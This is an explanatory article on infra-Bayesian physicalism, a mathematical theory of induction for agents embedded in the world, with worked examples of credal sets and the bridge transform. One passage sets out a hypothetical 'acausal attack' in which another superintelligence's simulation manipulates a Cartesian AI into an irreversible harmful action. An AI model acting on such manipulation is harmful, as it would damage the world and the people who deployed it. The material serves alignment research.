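# Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a theory of induction for agents that are part of the world

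## Background: induction by an agent inside the world, and beliefs held as sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical framework for an agent that learns about the world and acts in it while treating itself as part of that world. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment (building AI systems that pursue the aims people intend), and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021. The agent holds beliefs about the state of the physical universe together with the outputs of computer programs. From these it works out which programs the universe is running and looks for its own among them. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy described an agent that knows its own source code and searches a bird's-eye description of the universe for places where that code runs. The agent should expect to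 see whatever inputs the code receives there.

IBP addresses naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of. The standard theories of ideal learning do not address this problem.

### Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the Cartesian agent

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is an idealised method for predicting a stream of data. It starts with every computer program that could have generated the stream and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 100-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. As data arrive, it discards the programs whose output disagrees with them and predicts the next item by a weighted vote of the rest. This formalises Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. If some program of n bits predicts the data correctly, the method's total error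 is at most proportional to n. No real computer can carry out the method, because no general procedure can determine what every program will output, but theorists use it as a standard for judging practical methods.

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent built on this predictor. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI weights them by length as before and at each step takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

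AIXI is a Cartesian agent, after Descartes' separation of mind from body. Kosoy and Appel describe the Cartesian picture as assuming that the universe divides cleanly into an agent and an environment, and that the two interact only through the agent's actions and the observations it receives. A physical computer fits this picture badly. It is made of the same matter as everything around it, and the laws of physics don't mark where the agent ends. Somebody built it, and somebody can rewire it or switch it off.

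A Cartesian agent's hypothesis has to predict what the agent observes, such as the pixel values from a camera, and no physical theory does that on its own. Quantum field theory, for example, describes fields. To get from fields to pixels, the agent needs a bridge rule, which locates the agent in the universe and translates the physical state there into observations. The rule also has to translate the agent's actions, such as a signal sent to a motor, into changes in the physical state. For AIXI, the laws of physics are therefore a hypothesis only when combined with a bridge rule. In her conversation with Filan, Kosoy contrasted the simple and elegant theory that physicists look for with this translation, which she called "something monstrous".

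### Five complaints

Kosoy and Appel's 2021 post opens with five problems for such an agent, four of them failures of reasoning and one concerning values. A theory that claims to solve naturalized induction should help with each.

The most basic complaint is that a bridge rule takes many bits to write down. The reason to favour short programs is the belief that the world follows simple laws, but a hypothesis that includes the wiring of a particular camera on a particular robot is not short. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. An agent that learns this way wastes effort on odd possibilities. Before it has any data, it considers being a random clump of dust in outer space about as plausible as being a robot, because the rule that reads observations off the dust is about as long as the rule that reads them off the robot's computer.

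Kosoy and Appel themselves raise a natural reply. In Solomonoff induction, extra bits in the true hypothesis add only a limited number of wrong predictions, so a bridge rule of a few thousand bits should cause at most a few thousand mistakes in total. They also grant that the rule is short compared with a full specification of the universe's state. They answer that this reasoning holds only for pure prediction, where the agent learns something from every mistake. Suppose instead that an agent earns a reward only by entering a password of n bits, and learns from a wrong entry only that it was wrong. The correct hypothesis is only n bits longer than the bare rules of the game, yet the time the agent needs to find it grows in proportion to 2ⁿ, so ten more bits make the search about a thousand times as long. A practical learner also has to test more candidate hypotheses, more often, as the true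 one gets longer. This argument seems right, but it shows only that long hypotheses can be hard to learn. It does not show that a physicalist agent would learn faster, and Kosoy and Appel said in 2021 that they had not yet proved any bound of that kind.

The next complaint can be illustrated with a towel thrown over the AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. Suppose the agent's hypothesis, which has worked well so far, consists of ordinary physics and a bridge rule. A rival hypothesis agrees with it as long as at least one pixel is lit, but adds that once all the pixels are black, the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) takes another value. A Cartesian agent can express "all pixels are black" very briefly, so the rival is only slightly longer than the original. If the addition takes, say, 15 bits, the rival starts with about 1/33,000 of the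 original's weight, and no observation before the first blackout can lower that ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then. An agent facing many such rivals is seriously unsure what will happen under the towel.

A physicist would dismiss the idea, because the state of one camera's pixels is a very complicated event when described in terms of fields and particles, and a law of nature that singled it out would be contrived. The Cartesian agent misses this because it measures simplicity from its own point of view, so it considers hypotheses in which events that are simple from there change the laws of physics. Of the five complaints, this one shows most clearly that the problem is the form of the hypotheses, which more data about the lit camera would not fix.

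A Cartesian agent also cannot explain its own origin. People count it in favour of the theory of evolution that it explains how they came to exist, and they then use the theory to make predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Cosmology supports similar reasoning. AIXI's hypotheses, however, begin with its first observation and assume that the agent exists to receive it, which leaves nothing for a theory of origins to explain. Kosoy told Filan that such agents are "ontologically incapable" of this kind of reasoning. A Cartesian agent could still learn evolutionary biology from fossils and laboratory cultures, but it could never favour a theory because it makes the agent's existence likely. Nor can it account for its own future destruction or modification, since its interface lasts forever by definition.

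The fourth complaint concerns what Kosoy and Appel call acausal attacks. They imagine a superintelligent Cartesian AI, Kappa, deployed in our universe, and another superintelligence, Mu, which lives in a purely hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours. Mu runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings. Kappa does not know in advance whether it lives in our universe or in one of Mu's simulations, and it gives more weight to the hypothesis with the shorter description. In our universe, the bridge rule has to pick out one computer from a large, messy physical state. Mu can arrange its simulation so that the rule for reading off Kappa's observations is very short, which makes the simulation hypothesis shorter overall. A difference of 500 bits would mean odds of 2⁵⁰⁰ to one, so Kappa becomes overwhelmingly confident that it is in a simulation. Mu's simulation matches our reality until a moment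 Mu chooses, then departs from it so that Kappa, acting on what it expects to happen next, takes an irreversible step in our world that serves Mu's ends.

No signal passes between the universes. The attack works only through Kappa's own reasoning about what Mu would do, so Kappa must be able to work out in some detail what agents in other universes want. A weaker system would be safe because it couldn't do this reasoning. This requirement makes the scenario speculative, and a reader may reasonably give it less weight than the towel example. But in both cases, a hypothesis gains probability because its link to the agent's senses is short to write down, regardless of how plausible its physics is.

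The last problem affects agents whose values refer to the world and not just to their own reward signal. Kosoy and Appel present solving it more as a side benefit of their approach than as a criticism of AIXI, but it belongs with the others. Suppose a designer wants an agent to value diamonds and defines a diamond as a certain lattice of carbon atoms, with atoms as little balls that have positions. The agent studies physics and finds that a theory of quantum fields, which has no little balls, predicts much better. Its definition of value now refers to objects that its best theory does not contain. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, an ontology being a list of the kinds of thing that exist. AIXI avoids it by caring only about a reward that arrives through its input channel, so it cannot care about anything it does not observe. An agent that values unobserved things needs a way to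 describe them that still works when its physical theory changes.

### Who built the framework, and what they called it

The phrase "naturalized induction" came into use around 2013 to 2015 in discussions on the forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment. Kosoy, a research associate of MIRI at the time, told Filan that, as far as she knew, the institute invented the name. She also mentioned an earlier attempt on the same problem, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which tried to extend AIXI to an agent embedded in its environment. In her view, the solution had problems, and Orseau and Ring did not follow it up much.

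IBP grew out of infra-Bayesianism, an earlier theory by the same two people. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) for cases where the true distribution may lie outside the set of models the agent considers. The entry places the theory within Kosoy's broader programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. In an interview with Filan (2021), months before IBP appeared, Kosoy claimed that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" in decision theory, or at least a very large class of them, with full mathematical rigour. Her main example was Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled some boxes according to its forecast of what the agent will choose. MIRI's researchers had proposed other decision theories for such problems but had never fully formalised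 them.

Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, wrote most of the proofs in terms of utilities, and Appel and Kosoy translated them into losses for publication. In the title, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: a Formal Theory of Naturalized Induction*, "infra-Bayesian" refers to the mathematics and "physicalism" to the idea that the agent is one physical thing among others. Kosoy has since become research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, two research organisations, while working on a doctorate at the Technion in Haifa.

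About a year after publishing the framework, Kosoy was still using its original name. She later renamed it Formal Computational Realism, which fits better with the vocabulary of academic philosophy. She had come to find "infra-Bayesian" confusing because the framework, though it does need imprecise probability, mixes Bayesian and frequentist ideas. She added "formal" to signal that it is a piece of mathematics as well as a philosophical position. Another reason for the change was that, on her reading, the framework can count as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless it is accompanied by beliefs about computable mathematics.

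Its nearest relatives in philosophy, she says, are ontic structural realism, which takes structure to be more fundamental than objects, and Luciano Floridi's informational realism, which Floridi (2004) presents as the view that the world is the totality of informational objects interacting with one another. The resemblance is loose, since neither view includes a rule for computing which programs a given universe runs. The older name persists in the title of *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 post that revises the framework. The post describes IBP as a formal version of computationalist metaphysics, the view that whether something exists depends on whether a particular computation takes place somewhere in the universe, in any way at all.

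### Beliefs as sets of measures

Bayesian theory expresses uncertainty as one probability distribution. Infra-Bayesianism also allows for Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which nobody assigns a single probability. It represents this uncertainty as a convex set of distributions, called a credal set in work on imprecise probability. The agent evaluates each action under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to it, then takes the action that fares best.

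IBP uses objects slightly more general than credal sets. Let X be a finite set of possibilities. A contribution on X is a function θ that gives every point x a number θ(x) ≥ 0, with the numbers adding up to at most 1. A probability distribution is a contribution whose numbers add up to exactly 1. One contribution lies below another if it gives no point more mass than the other does.

An ultracontribution on X is a non-empty set Θ of contributions that is closed (it includes its own boundary), convex (it includes every mixture of its members), and downward closed (if θ belongs to Θ, so does every contribution below θ). Kosoy and Appel use the longer name "homogenous ultracontribution", and they call the set an ultradistribution when it includes at least one probability distribution.

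A loss f assigns each point a number, and smaller numbers are better. The worst-case expectation of f under the belief Θ is

Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) f(x).

The prefix "ultra" refers to this maximum of a loss, and "infra" refers to the minimum of a utility. Both formulations lead to the same decisions.

For example, let X consist of two points, "rain" and "dry". Somebody leaving home can take an umbrella or leave it behind. The nuisance of carrying it is a loss of 0.3 in any weather, while leaving it behind means a loss of 1 in rain and 0 otherwise. Under a single distribution that gives rain a probability of 0.25, leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. Taking it has an expected loss of 0.3, so leaving it is the better choice.

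Suppose now that the person knows only that the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. A contribution is a pair (a, b), where a is the mass on rain and b is the mass on dry. The belief starts with the distributions from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.6), and downward closure adds every contribution below them. This gives all pairs of non-negative numbers with a ≤ 0.4, b ≤ 0.9 and a + b ≤ 1, which form a five-sided region in the plane. The worst case for leaving the umbrella is (0.4, 0.6), with a loss of 0.4. The loss for taking it is 0.3 × (a + b), which is at most 0.3, so the decision changes and the person takes the umbrella.

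| Belief about rain | Loss if left at home | Loss if taken | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | leave it |
| Probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | take it |
| Total uncertainty | 1 | 0.3 | take it |

The last row uses the largest possible belief, total uncertainty on X. This is the set of all contributions on X, here the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The worst-case contribution can put all its mass on the point with the highest loss, so the expectation of a non-negative loss is its maximum value. Every other belief on X is a subset of total uncertainty. Learning more means holding a smaller set, which cannot raise the worst-case loss.

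Averaging over the set would produce a single probability again. Spreading weight evenly over the probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4, for example, gives 0.25, as in the first row of the table. Kosoy told Filan that any average leads back to an ordinary Bayesian belief, with the same guarantees and limits, and that on infinite-dimensional sets it is not even clear what the average would be. Using the worst case guarantees that if the true distribution lies anywhere in the set, the agent's expected loss does not exceed the number it calculated. The drawback is excess caution, since somebody who always prepares for a 40 per cent chance of rain will carry an umbrella on many dry days.

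Measures with a total below 1 never make the worst case in the table higher than the probability distributions already make it, but they become useful when the agent supposes something. For example, suppose the person keeps only the part of each contribution on "dry". This leaves the set of pairs (0, b) with b at most 0.9. The set contains no probability distribution, because every distribution in the original belief placed at least a tenth of its mass on rain, and the supposition removed that mass. The worst-case expectation of a constant loss of 1 is now 0.9. Missing mass adds no loss to this expectation, so it is in effect treated as the best possible outcome. In IBP, this convention has large consequences when an agent asks what would follow if it adopted a given policy.

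A function s from X to a second set Y turns a belief about X into a belief about Y, called its pushforward. The pushforward of a contribution θ gives each point of Y the total mass of the points that s sends there. For example, if s labels each face of a die "odd" or "even", the pushforward turns the probabilities of the six faces into the probabilities of those two labels. Applying this to every member of Θ gives the pushforward of Θ, written s⁎Θ. The worst-case expectation of a loss g on Y under s⁎Θ equals the worst-case expectation of g(s(x)) under Θ.

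The link between X and Y may be uncertain. A map K then assigns each x an ultracontribution on Y instead of a single point, and the pushforward K⁎Θ collects every result of choosing a member of Θ and then, for each x separately, a member of K(x). For example, let Y describe whether the road is wet. Rain makes the road wet. On a dry day the road could be in either state, because a street-cleaning lorry may have passed, so K assigns "dry" total uncertainty over the two states. Under the belief in the table's second row, a loss of 1 for a wet road has a worst case of 1, because the lorry may have come if it did not rain. A loss of 1 for a road that is not wet has a worst case of 0.9, when rain has its minimum probability of 0.1 and no lorry comes. The agent therefore knows only that the probability of a wet road is at least 0.1. IBP uses the same kind of map to express that a physical state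 depends on the output of a program the agent has not yet run.

### Why one distribution is not enough

So far, sets of distributions have been permissible, but an agent inside the world can hardly avoid them. Bayesian learning has good guarantees when the agent's hypotheses include the truth or something near it, a condition called realizability. An agent that is part of the universe cannot meet this condition, because the universe contains the agent and much else, and a complete and usable model of it would have to be larger than the agent.

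The claim needs some care, because a program can contain a full copy of its own source code, a technique called quining that IBP relies on. But an agent can have its own code without knowing what the code will output. If an agent could predict the world completely, it would have a prediction of its own next action before it had decided, and it could then do something else. Other agents cause the same problem. In Newcomb's problem the predictor simulates the agent, so the agent cannot also simulate the predictor, and if two agents each try to model the other completely, at least one must fail.

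A slightly wrong model may do more than slight damage, as an example that Kosoy discussed with Filan shows. An agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern that the agent could learn, while the bits on odd days fit none of its hypotheses. Kosoy pointed out that ordinary Bayesian updating may then fail on the even days too.

As an invented example, let the even bits be fair coin flips, and let a third of the odd bits be ones. Hypothesis A describes the even bits correctly and treats the odd bits as fair. Hypothesis B wrongly gives ones a probability of 0.6 on even days but is right about the odd days. On average, A loses about 0.08 bits of evidence on each odd day, and B loses about 0.03 on each even day. After 2,000 days the expected odds in favour of B are around 2⁵² to one, so the agent is almost certain of B's false claim about the even bits, the only part of the sequence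 that it had understood. A hypothesis in the form of a set avoids this error by stating that the even bits are fair and leaving the odd bits open.

An agent in a universe larger than itself is in the same position as the observer of those bits. It can find regularities, such as the laws of physics, but it has no complete account of the universe. Among other things, it doesn't know the outputs of programs that take too long to run or its own future choices. Kosoy thinks Knightian uncertainty about these matters is what makes the theory's central questions meaningful. Without it, the answer to whether the universe runs a given program would always be yes, even for a program that adds two and two.

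## Stating a hypothesis about physics and computation together

Stating a hypothesis in IBP requires several choices. Some are fixed for the agent whatever it believes, and others vary between hypotheses.

### Programs and their outputs

Stating a hypothesis starts with choosing a finite set R of programs that the agent's computer can run and a finite alphabet Σ of possible outputs, often just 0 and 1. A computational universe y is a function from R to Σ, so it specifies the output of every program in R. Γ is the set of all such functions. With outputs 0 and 1, three programs give 2³ = 8 computational universes, and a hundred programs give about 10³⁰.

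R might include a program that tests whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, and another that computes the colour of one cell in a simulated grid after a million steps. It must also include programs that compute what the agent would do after each possible history. An action usually takes more than one symbol to write, so several programs each output one symbol of it.

Most universes in Γ contain wrong answers to calculations. In some, 7 × 9 equals 16. Γ includes them because an agent that has not done a calculation cannot rule out the wrong answers. A hypothesis can still exclude some universes. For example, if two programs add the same numbers by different methods, a hypothesis can assign zero mass to universes where their outputs differ.

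Some programs never halt and so have no output, but every y still assigns them one. Filan asked Kosoy about this, using the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. She pointed out that no single program settles the conjecture by running, since any finite run checks it only up to some limit. Consider a program that searches for a counterexample and outputs 1 when it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, but some members of Γ still give it the output 0 and others give it 1.

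Kosoy and Appel first considered modelling which programs halt, then concluded that they did not need to. An entry in y says what a program outputs if it halts. If the program never halts, nothing that happens in the physical universe can contradict the entry, so the agent stays uncertain about it forever but loses nothing as a result. Strictly speaking, this means there is no single true y, but the undetermined entries never affect anything the agent could check.

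### Physical states and the joint belief

Φ is the set of physical states that a hypothesis allows. Each state x in Φ normally describes the universe across all of space and time, rather than at a single moment. For a two-colour cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change colour by a fixed rule) on a 10 by 10 grid over ten time steps, Φ could be the set of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ colour histories of the grid. Most of these histories break the rule, and the belief assigns them no mass. Kosoy and Appel take Φ to be finite, like Γ, to keep the mathematics simple.

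The hypothesis Θ is an ultracontribution on Γ × Φ, the set of all pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. It must include at least one full probability distribution, so that no probability mass is missing from the start. Θ is useful because the beliefs it describes about computation and physics can depend on each other, which Kosoy calls entanglement (unrelated to quantum entanglement). Somebody who starts a long calculation on a computer doesn't know the result or what number will appear on the screen, but does know that the two will match. When Filan asked whether beliefs about computation and physics should be entangled, Kosoy answered that "otherwise it's just not going to work".

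In the cellular automaton, the dependence comes from the rule. If the starting colours are known and a program in R computes the final colour of the corner cell, then universes in which that program outputs "black" are paired with histories in which the corner ends up black.

### One program and a lamp

The smallest interesting case has one program, which outputs either 0 or 1, so Γ has two members, called 0 and 1 here. The physical world consists of a lamp, and Φ = {on, off}. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The agent has total uncertainty about the output.

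To build Θ, let q be the probability that the output is 0. Each value of q from 0 to 1 gives one distribution over the four pairs:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.9q | 0.1q |
| Output 1 | 0.3(1 − q) | 0.7(1 − q) |

Θ consists of all these distributions, for every q, together with every contribution below any of them. This is the construction that joined the weather to the wet road, with the output in place of the weather and an exact distribution over the lamp for each output. A contribution θ therefore belongs to Θ exactly when

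max(θ(0, on)/0.9, θ(0, off)/0.1) + max(θ(1, on)/0.3, θ(1, off)/0.7) ≤ 1.

The first maximum is the smallest q that allows the mass on output 0, and the second is the smallest 1 − q that allows the mass on output 1. With q = ½, the distribution that puts 0.45, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35 on the four pairs just satisfies the condition. The uniform distribution, with 0.25 on each pair, fails badly because it makes "output 0, lamp off" far too likely.

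Worst-case expected losses show what the agent believes. The worst case is 1 whether the loss of 1 is for output 0 or output 1, so the agent knows nothing about the output taken alone. If the loss is 1 when the lamp is lit, the worst case is 0.9, so the agent believes the lamp is lit with probability at most 0.9. If the loss is 1 when the lamp is unlit, the worst case is 0.7, so the probability that it is lit is at least 0.3.

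Because of the entanglement, looking at the lamp helps in guessing the output. Somebody who guesses 0 when the lamp is on and 1 when it is off is wrong with probability 0.1 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1, so at most 0.3. If the lamp were on half the time regardless of the output, the same guess would be wrong half the time. The lamp in Θ therefore gives partial information about the program's output, and the bridge transform turns this partial dependence into a belief about whether the universe runs the program.

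Setting q = ½ and using the single distribution above, as a Bayesian might, ruins the hypothesis for IBP, though it would be harmless if the only aim were to predict the lamp. The bridge transform moves mass from one output to the other, with the lamp unchanged, and checks whether the result still lies within the agent's belief. Under the single distribution, moving mass from "output 1, lamp on" to "output 0, lamp on" raises the second pair above its allotted 0.45. Moves in the other direction, or with the lamp off, fail in the same way. The program therefore counts as running whether the lamp is on or off. Fixing the output has the same effect, because IBP treats whatever a hypothesis assumes about Γ as information present in the physical world.

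### Many hypotheses, each with its own physics

An agent that is still learning needs many hypotheses. Each has its own Φ, because theories of physics describe the world in different terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. IBP can allow this because the agent's losses and its choice of policy refer to the outputs of programs and to which of those outputs the physical world reveals, and never directly to Φ. Γ therefore has to be the same in every hypothesis. If two hypotheses used different sets of programs, a loss defined on one set would have no meaning under the other, and the agent could not look for its own code in both.

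Kosoy and Appel considered an alternative in which every hypothesis would come with a translation from its own Φ into one fixed vocabulary of things the agent values, such as paperclips. They rejected it because the translation is another bridge rule, open to the same abuses. A theory in which physics changes once all the paperclips are red would be only slightly more complex, like the one about the towel, and a hostile hypothesis could come with a very short translation, as in the case of Mu.

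In the simplest version, the prior over these hypotheses is an ordinary probability distribution. Each hypothesis Θᵢ has its own state space Φᵢ and a single weight ζ(i), and the weights add up to 1, so Knightian uncertainty occurs only within individual hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel note that the theory could easily accommodate more general priors.

Combining the hypotheses takes some care, because averaging them first can hide the connection between the lamp and the program. Suppose that the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1 under one hypothesis, and exactly when the output is 0 under another. Under either hypothesis, the lamp reveals the output completely. If we give each hypothesis a weight of ½ and average them over the same two lamp states, the result includes one distribution with output 0 and another with output 1, and the lamp is on half the time in both. The lamp now seems to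 have nothing to do with the program.

IBP avoids this by applying the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and discarding the physical state before averaging. Kosoy and Appel proved that the answer is the same if we instead put all the state spaces side by side in one large space, average the hypotheses there, and apply the transform once. In the large space, "on" under the first hypothesis and "on" under the second are different states.

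The weights should favour simple hypotheses, but Kosoy and Appel did not define such a prior in 2021 and listed finding a natural definition among the open tasks. In a conversation with Filan, Kosoy sketched a prior that would assign weights to oracle machines, whereas Solomonoff's assigns them to ordinary programs. An oracle machine is a program that can also consult an outside source of answers, and the Knightian uncertainty would be about what those answers are.

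Filan also asked how much work it takes to specify which physical situations count as which computations. Kosoy replied that the agent starts from a prior in which any entanglement is possible, or none, and that evidence narrows this down. (Strictly, the agent never revises the prior. It chooses a whole policy in advance, which prescribes for each history actions suited to the hypotheses that fit it.) This explains how an agent could learn the dependence, but not how many bits a hypothesis needs to express it. For a cellular automaton, the rule specifies the dependence with almost no extra bits. For a robot's processor described in terms of quantum fields, nobody has counted the bits, and IBP's advantage over bridge rules depends on the number being small.

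### Whether the physical states are needed

In the comments on the 2021 post, a reader asked why the prior should include Φ instead of being over Γ alone. The calculations discard Φ before evaluating any loss, and the key definitions don't use it.

Kosoy replied that Γ alone is not enough, because losses and counterfactuals depend on a pair (y, α), where α is the set of computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish. A prior over such pairs would be enough in principle. She thought the right one was arguably obtained by applying the bridge transform to a simplicity prior over joint beliefs about Γ and Φ. She also noticed that it might be roughly equivalent to put a simplicity prior directly on beliefs about pairs, using only beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged. The framework could then drop Φ but would still need the bridge transform. She left the matter open,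 since finding the ultimate prior for general intelligence is a large unsolved problem and Φ may turn out to be necessary for specifying it.

She also corrected the question's assumption that Φ was meant to solve the problem of values that refer to an outdated ontology. IBP instead addresses that problem by taking the pairs (y, α) as the right ontology for values, whatever physics turns out to be.

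The 2025 revision of the framework partly removes the need for Φ. Its hypotheses are beliefs about pairs (y, α) that satisfy a consistency condition, and each can also be obtained by applying the revised transform to a joint belief about Γ and some Φ. This determines which beliefs are possible but not how to weight them. Φ is only a convenient notation if simplicity measured on pairs agrees with simplicity measured on physical theories. Otherwise Φ matters a great deal, because physicists' theories are short when they describe physical states, and nobody has shown that they stay short as statements about programs.

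### The agent's computer and its sensors

The agent's actions and observations are not part of Θ. They enter through a separate relation, which concerns the computer the agent uses for experiments. A destiny d is a full record of actions and observations up to the time horizon. Kosoy and Appel assume a relation C between destinies and computational universes, and write dCy when d is consistent with y. They leave open how the agent operates the computer, but give an example. Suppose one action is the command to run program r, and the next observation is the computer returning the output i. A destiny that contains this sequence is consistent only with universes y for which y(r) = i.

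If r is the lamp's program, a destiny in which the agent runs r and reads 1 is consistent only with universe 1. If the agent never runs r, the destiny is consistent with both universes. If it runs r twice and reads 0 then 1, the destiny is consistent with neither.

C picks out the destinies in which everything the computer returned was true, and the rule for evaluating policies holds the agent responsible for its actions only along those. C does not guarantee that the hardware works. Kosoy told Filan that without such a restriction the agent could not learn from its computer, because a machine with bugs might have returned anything. A separate condition covers whether the actions in a destiny are the ones that the agent's policy prescribes. Like Γ, C is the same for every hypothesis.

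In a physicalist hypothesis, Φ describes the camera in the same terms as a rock. The agent's observations follow from the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's program. Adding the camera's pixel values to each physical state, as someone used to Cartesian models might want to, would bring back the bridge rule and the trouble with the towel. Kosoy and Appel do once use the set of destinies as Φ, to check that the theory agrees with the Cartesian one when the agent does have a boundary.

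## Computing which computations the universe runs: the bridge transform

A hypothesis Θ describes how the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world depend on each other, but it doesn't list the programs that the universe runs. The bridge transform derives that list from this dependence alone, as far as Θ allows.

On AXRP, Kosoy explained the idea by comparing two counterfactuals for a program with two possible outputs, one counterfactual for each output. Each counterfactual keeps only the contributions in Θ that put no mass on the other output. If the physical world looks the same in both, the agent cannot be sure that the universe runs the program. If the two have no physical state in common, the universe certainly runs it. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe runs it. The formal definition extends this comparison to any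 number of programs, including programs whose outputs depend on each other.

### Manifest facts

The transform attaches a third item, α, to every pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x. α is the set of computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish. If 7 × 9 = 63 in every member of α, then the physical world determines the product, and the program that computes it counts as realized. If the product is 63 in some members of α, 16 in others and 42 in the rest, then nothing in the whole history of the universe can depend on it. In that case, nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out seven rows of nine tiles.

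A fact about computations is manifest if it holds in every member of α, so a smaller α makes more facts manifest. Every program in R is realized if α contains only y, and none is realized if α is all of Γ.

In the simplest case, α consists of all the universes that agree with y on certain programs. Those programs are realized, and the others, which can have any outputs, are not. But α can also be a set that no list of programs describes. For example, suppose a program outputs a decimal digit, and the only trace of it in the world is a light that comes on for odd digits. When the light is on, α contains the universes with outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the light determines that the output is odd but not which odd digit it is. Or suppose a lamp is lit exactly when two programs, each with output 0 or 1, give different outputs. An unlit lamp leaves two universes in α, one where both outputs are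 0 and one where both are 1. The lamp then shows that the outputs agree, although neither program is realized. Kosoy and Appel call the first case partial realization and the second entanglement.

"Realized" is also broader than the everyday sense of "run". Suppose two programs test whether a number is prime, one by slow trial division and one by a fast method. If Θ puts no mass on universes in which they disagree, then any physical trace that determines the output of one also determines the output of the other. Both count as realized, even if the machine ran only the fast one. An agent that had not yet established that the two programs agree could not draw this conclusion.

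### The definition

Let Θ be an ultracontribution on Γ × Φ. Its bridge transform, Br(Θ), is a set of contributions on triples (y, α, x). A contribution ω belongs to Br(Θ) exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. ω puts mass only on triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the following procedure produces a member of Θ. Replace y by s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x as they are. Delete the mass on triples in which s(y) is not a member of α. Then discard α.

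The first condition means that the physical world never rules out the computational universe that the triple treats as true. The second condition gives α its meaning. An agent that puts mass on a set α claims that the physical state could have been the same whichever member of α was the true computational universe. It can claim this only if it already considers those alternatives possible, so replacing y with any other member of α must give a result that is still in its belief Θ. The claim does not cover universes outside α, so the procedure deletes any mass that moves there.

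For calculations, *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i*, the appendix that contains the proofs, replaces the second condition with an equivalent inequality. For every function s and every loss g with values between 0 and 1,

Σ ω(y, α, x) g(s(y), x) ≤ Θ(g),

where the sum includes only the triples in which s(y) is a member of α.

In the simplest case, ω puts all its mass on a single triple (y, α, x). It then belongs to Br(Θ) exactly when, for every y′ in α, Θ contains the distribution that puts all its mass on (y′, x). Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when a program outputs 0, and the agent has total uncertainty about the output. The triple (0, {0, 1}, on) fails, because the function that sends both outputs to 1 produces "output 1, lamp on", which Θ excludes. The triple (0, {0}, on) passes, because the same function moves its mass outside α, where the procedure deletes it. So the lit lamp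 makes the output manifest.

One program with two possible outputs allows only four functions s. Three such programs have eight computational universes and 8⁸ functions, or about 16.8 million, so checking them one by one soon becomes infeasible. Kosoy and Appel leave the computational complexity of the transform open.

### The lamp, worked through

In the lamp hypothesis from the previous section, the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1, and the agent has total uncertainty about the output. By the first condition, ω can put mass on four combinations of output and α, each with the lamp on or off. Call the masses

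- a for output 0 with α = {0},
- b for output 0 with α = {0, 1},
- c for output 1 with α = {1},
- d for output 1 with α = {0, 1}.

The program is unrealized in the cases with masses b and d. Applying the procedure to each of the four functions gives the following masses for each state of the lamp.

| Function s | Mass on output 0 | Mass on output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the output alone | a + b | c + d |
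| Always 0 | a + b + d | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0 | b + c + d |
| Swap 0 and 1 | d | b |

Every row has to belong to Θ. A contribution with all its mass on output 0 belongs to Θ if it puts at most 0.9 on "lamp on" and at most 0.1 on "lamp off". For a contribution with all its mass on output 1, the limits are 0.3 and 0.7.

The "always 0" row therefore limits b + d to 0.1 when the lamp is off, and the "always 1" row limits it to 0.3 when the lamp is on, so the total mass on "unrealized" is at most 0.4.

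The following distribution, with all its mass on output 0, reaches this limit:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0, α = {0} (realized) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Output 0, α = {0, 1} (unrealized) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Leaving the output alone or setting it to 0 gives 0.9 and 0.1 on output 0, which Θ contains. Setting it to 1 or swapping gives 0.3 and 0.1 on output 1, which is within the limits of 0.3 and 0.7. All four rows pass, so the upper probability that the program is unrealized (the worst-case expectation of a loss of 1 in that event) is exactly 0.4.

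Proposition 2.6 gives the general rule for one program with two possible outputs and total uncertainty between them. The upper probability that the program is unrealized is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here that event is the lamp being lit, so d = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the upper probability is again 0.4. The proof in the appendix uses the same two steps as above, an upper bound from the constant functions and a distribution that reaches it.

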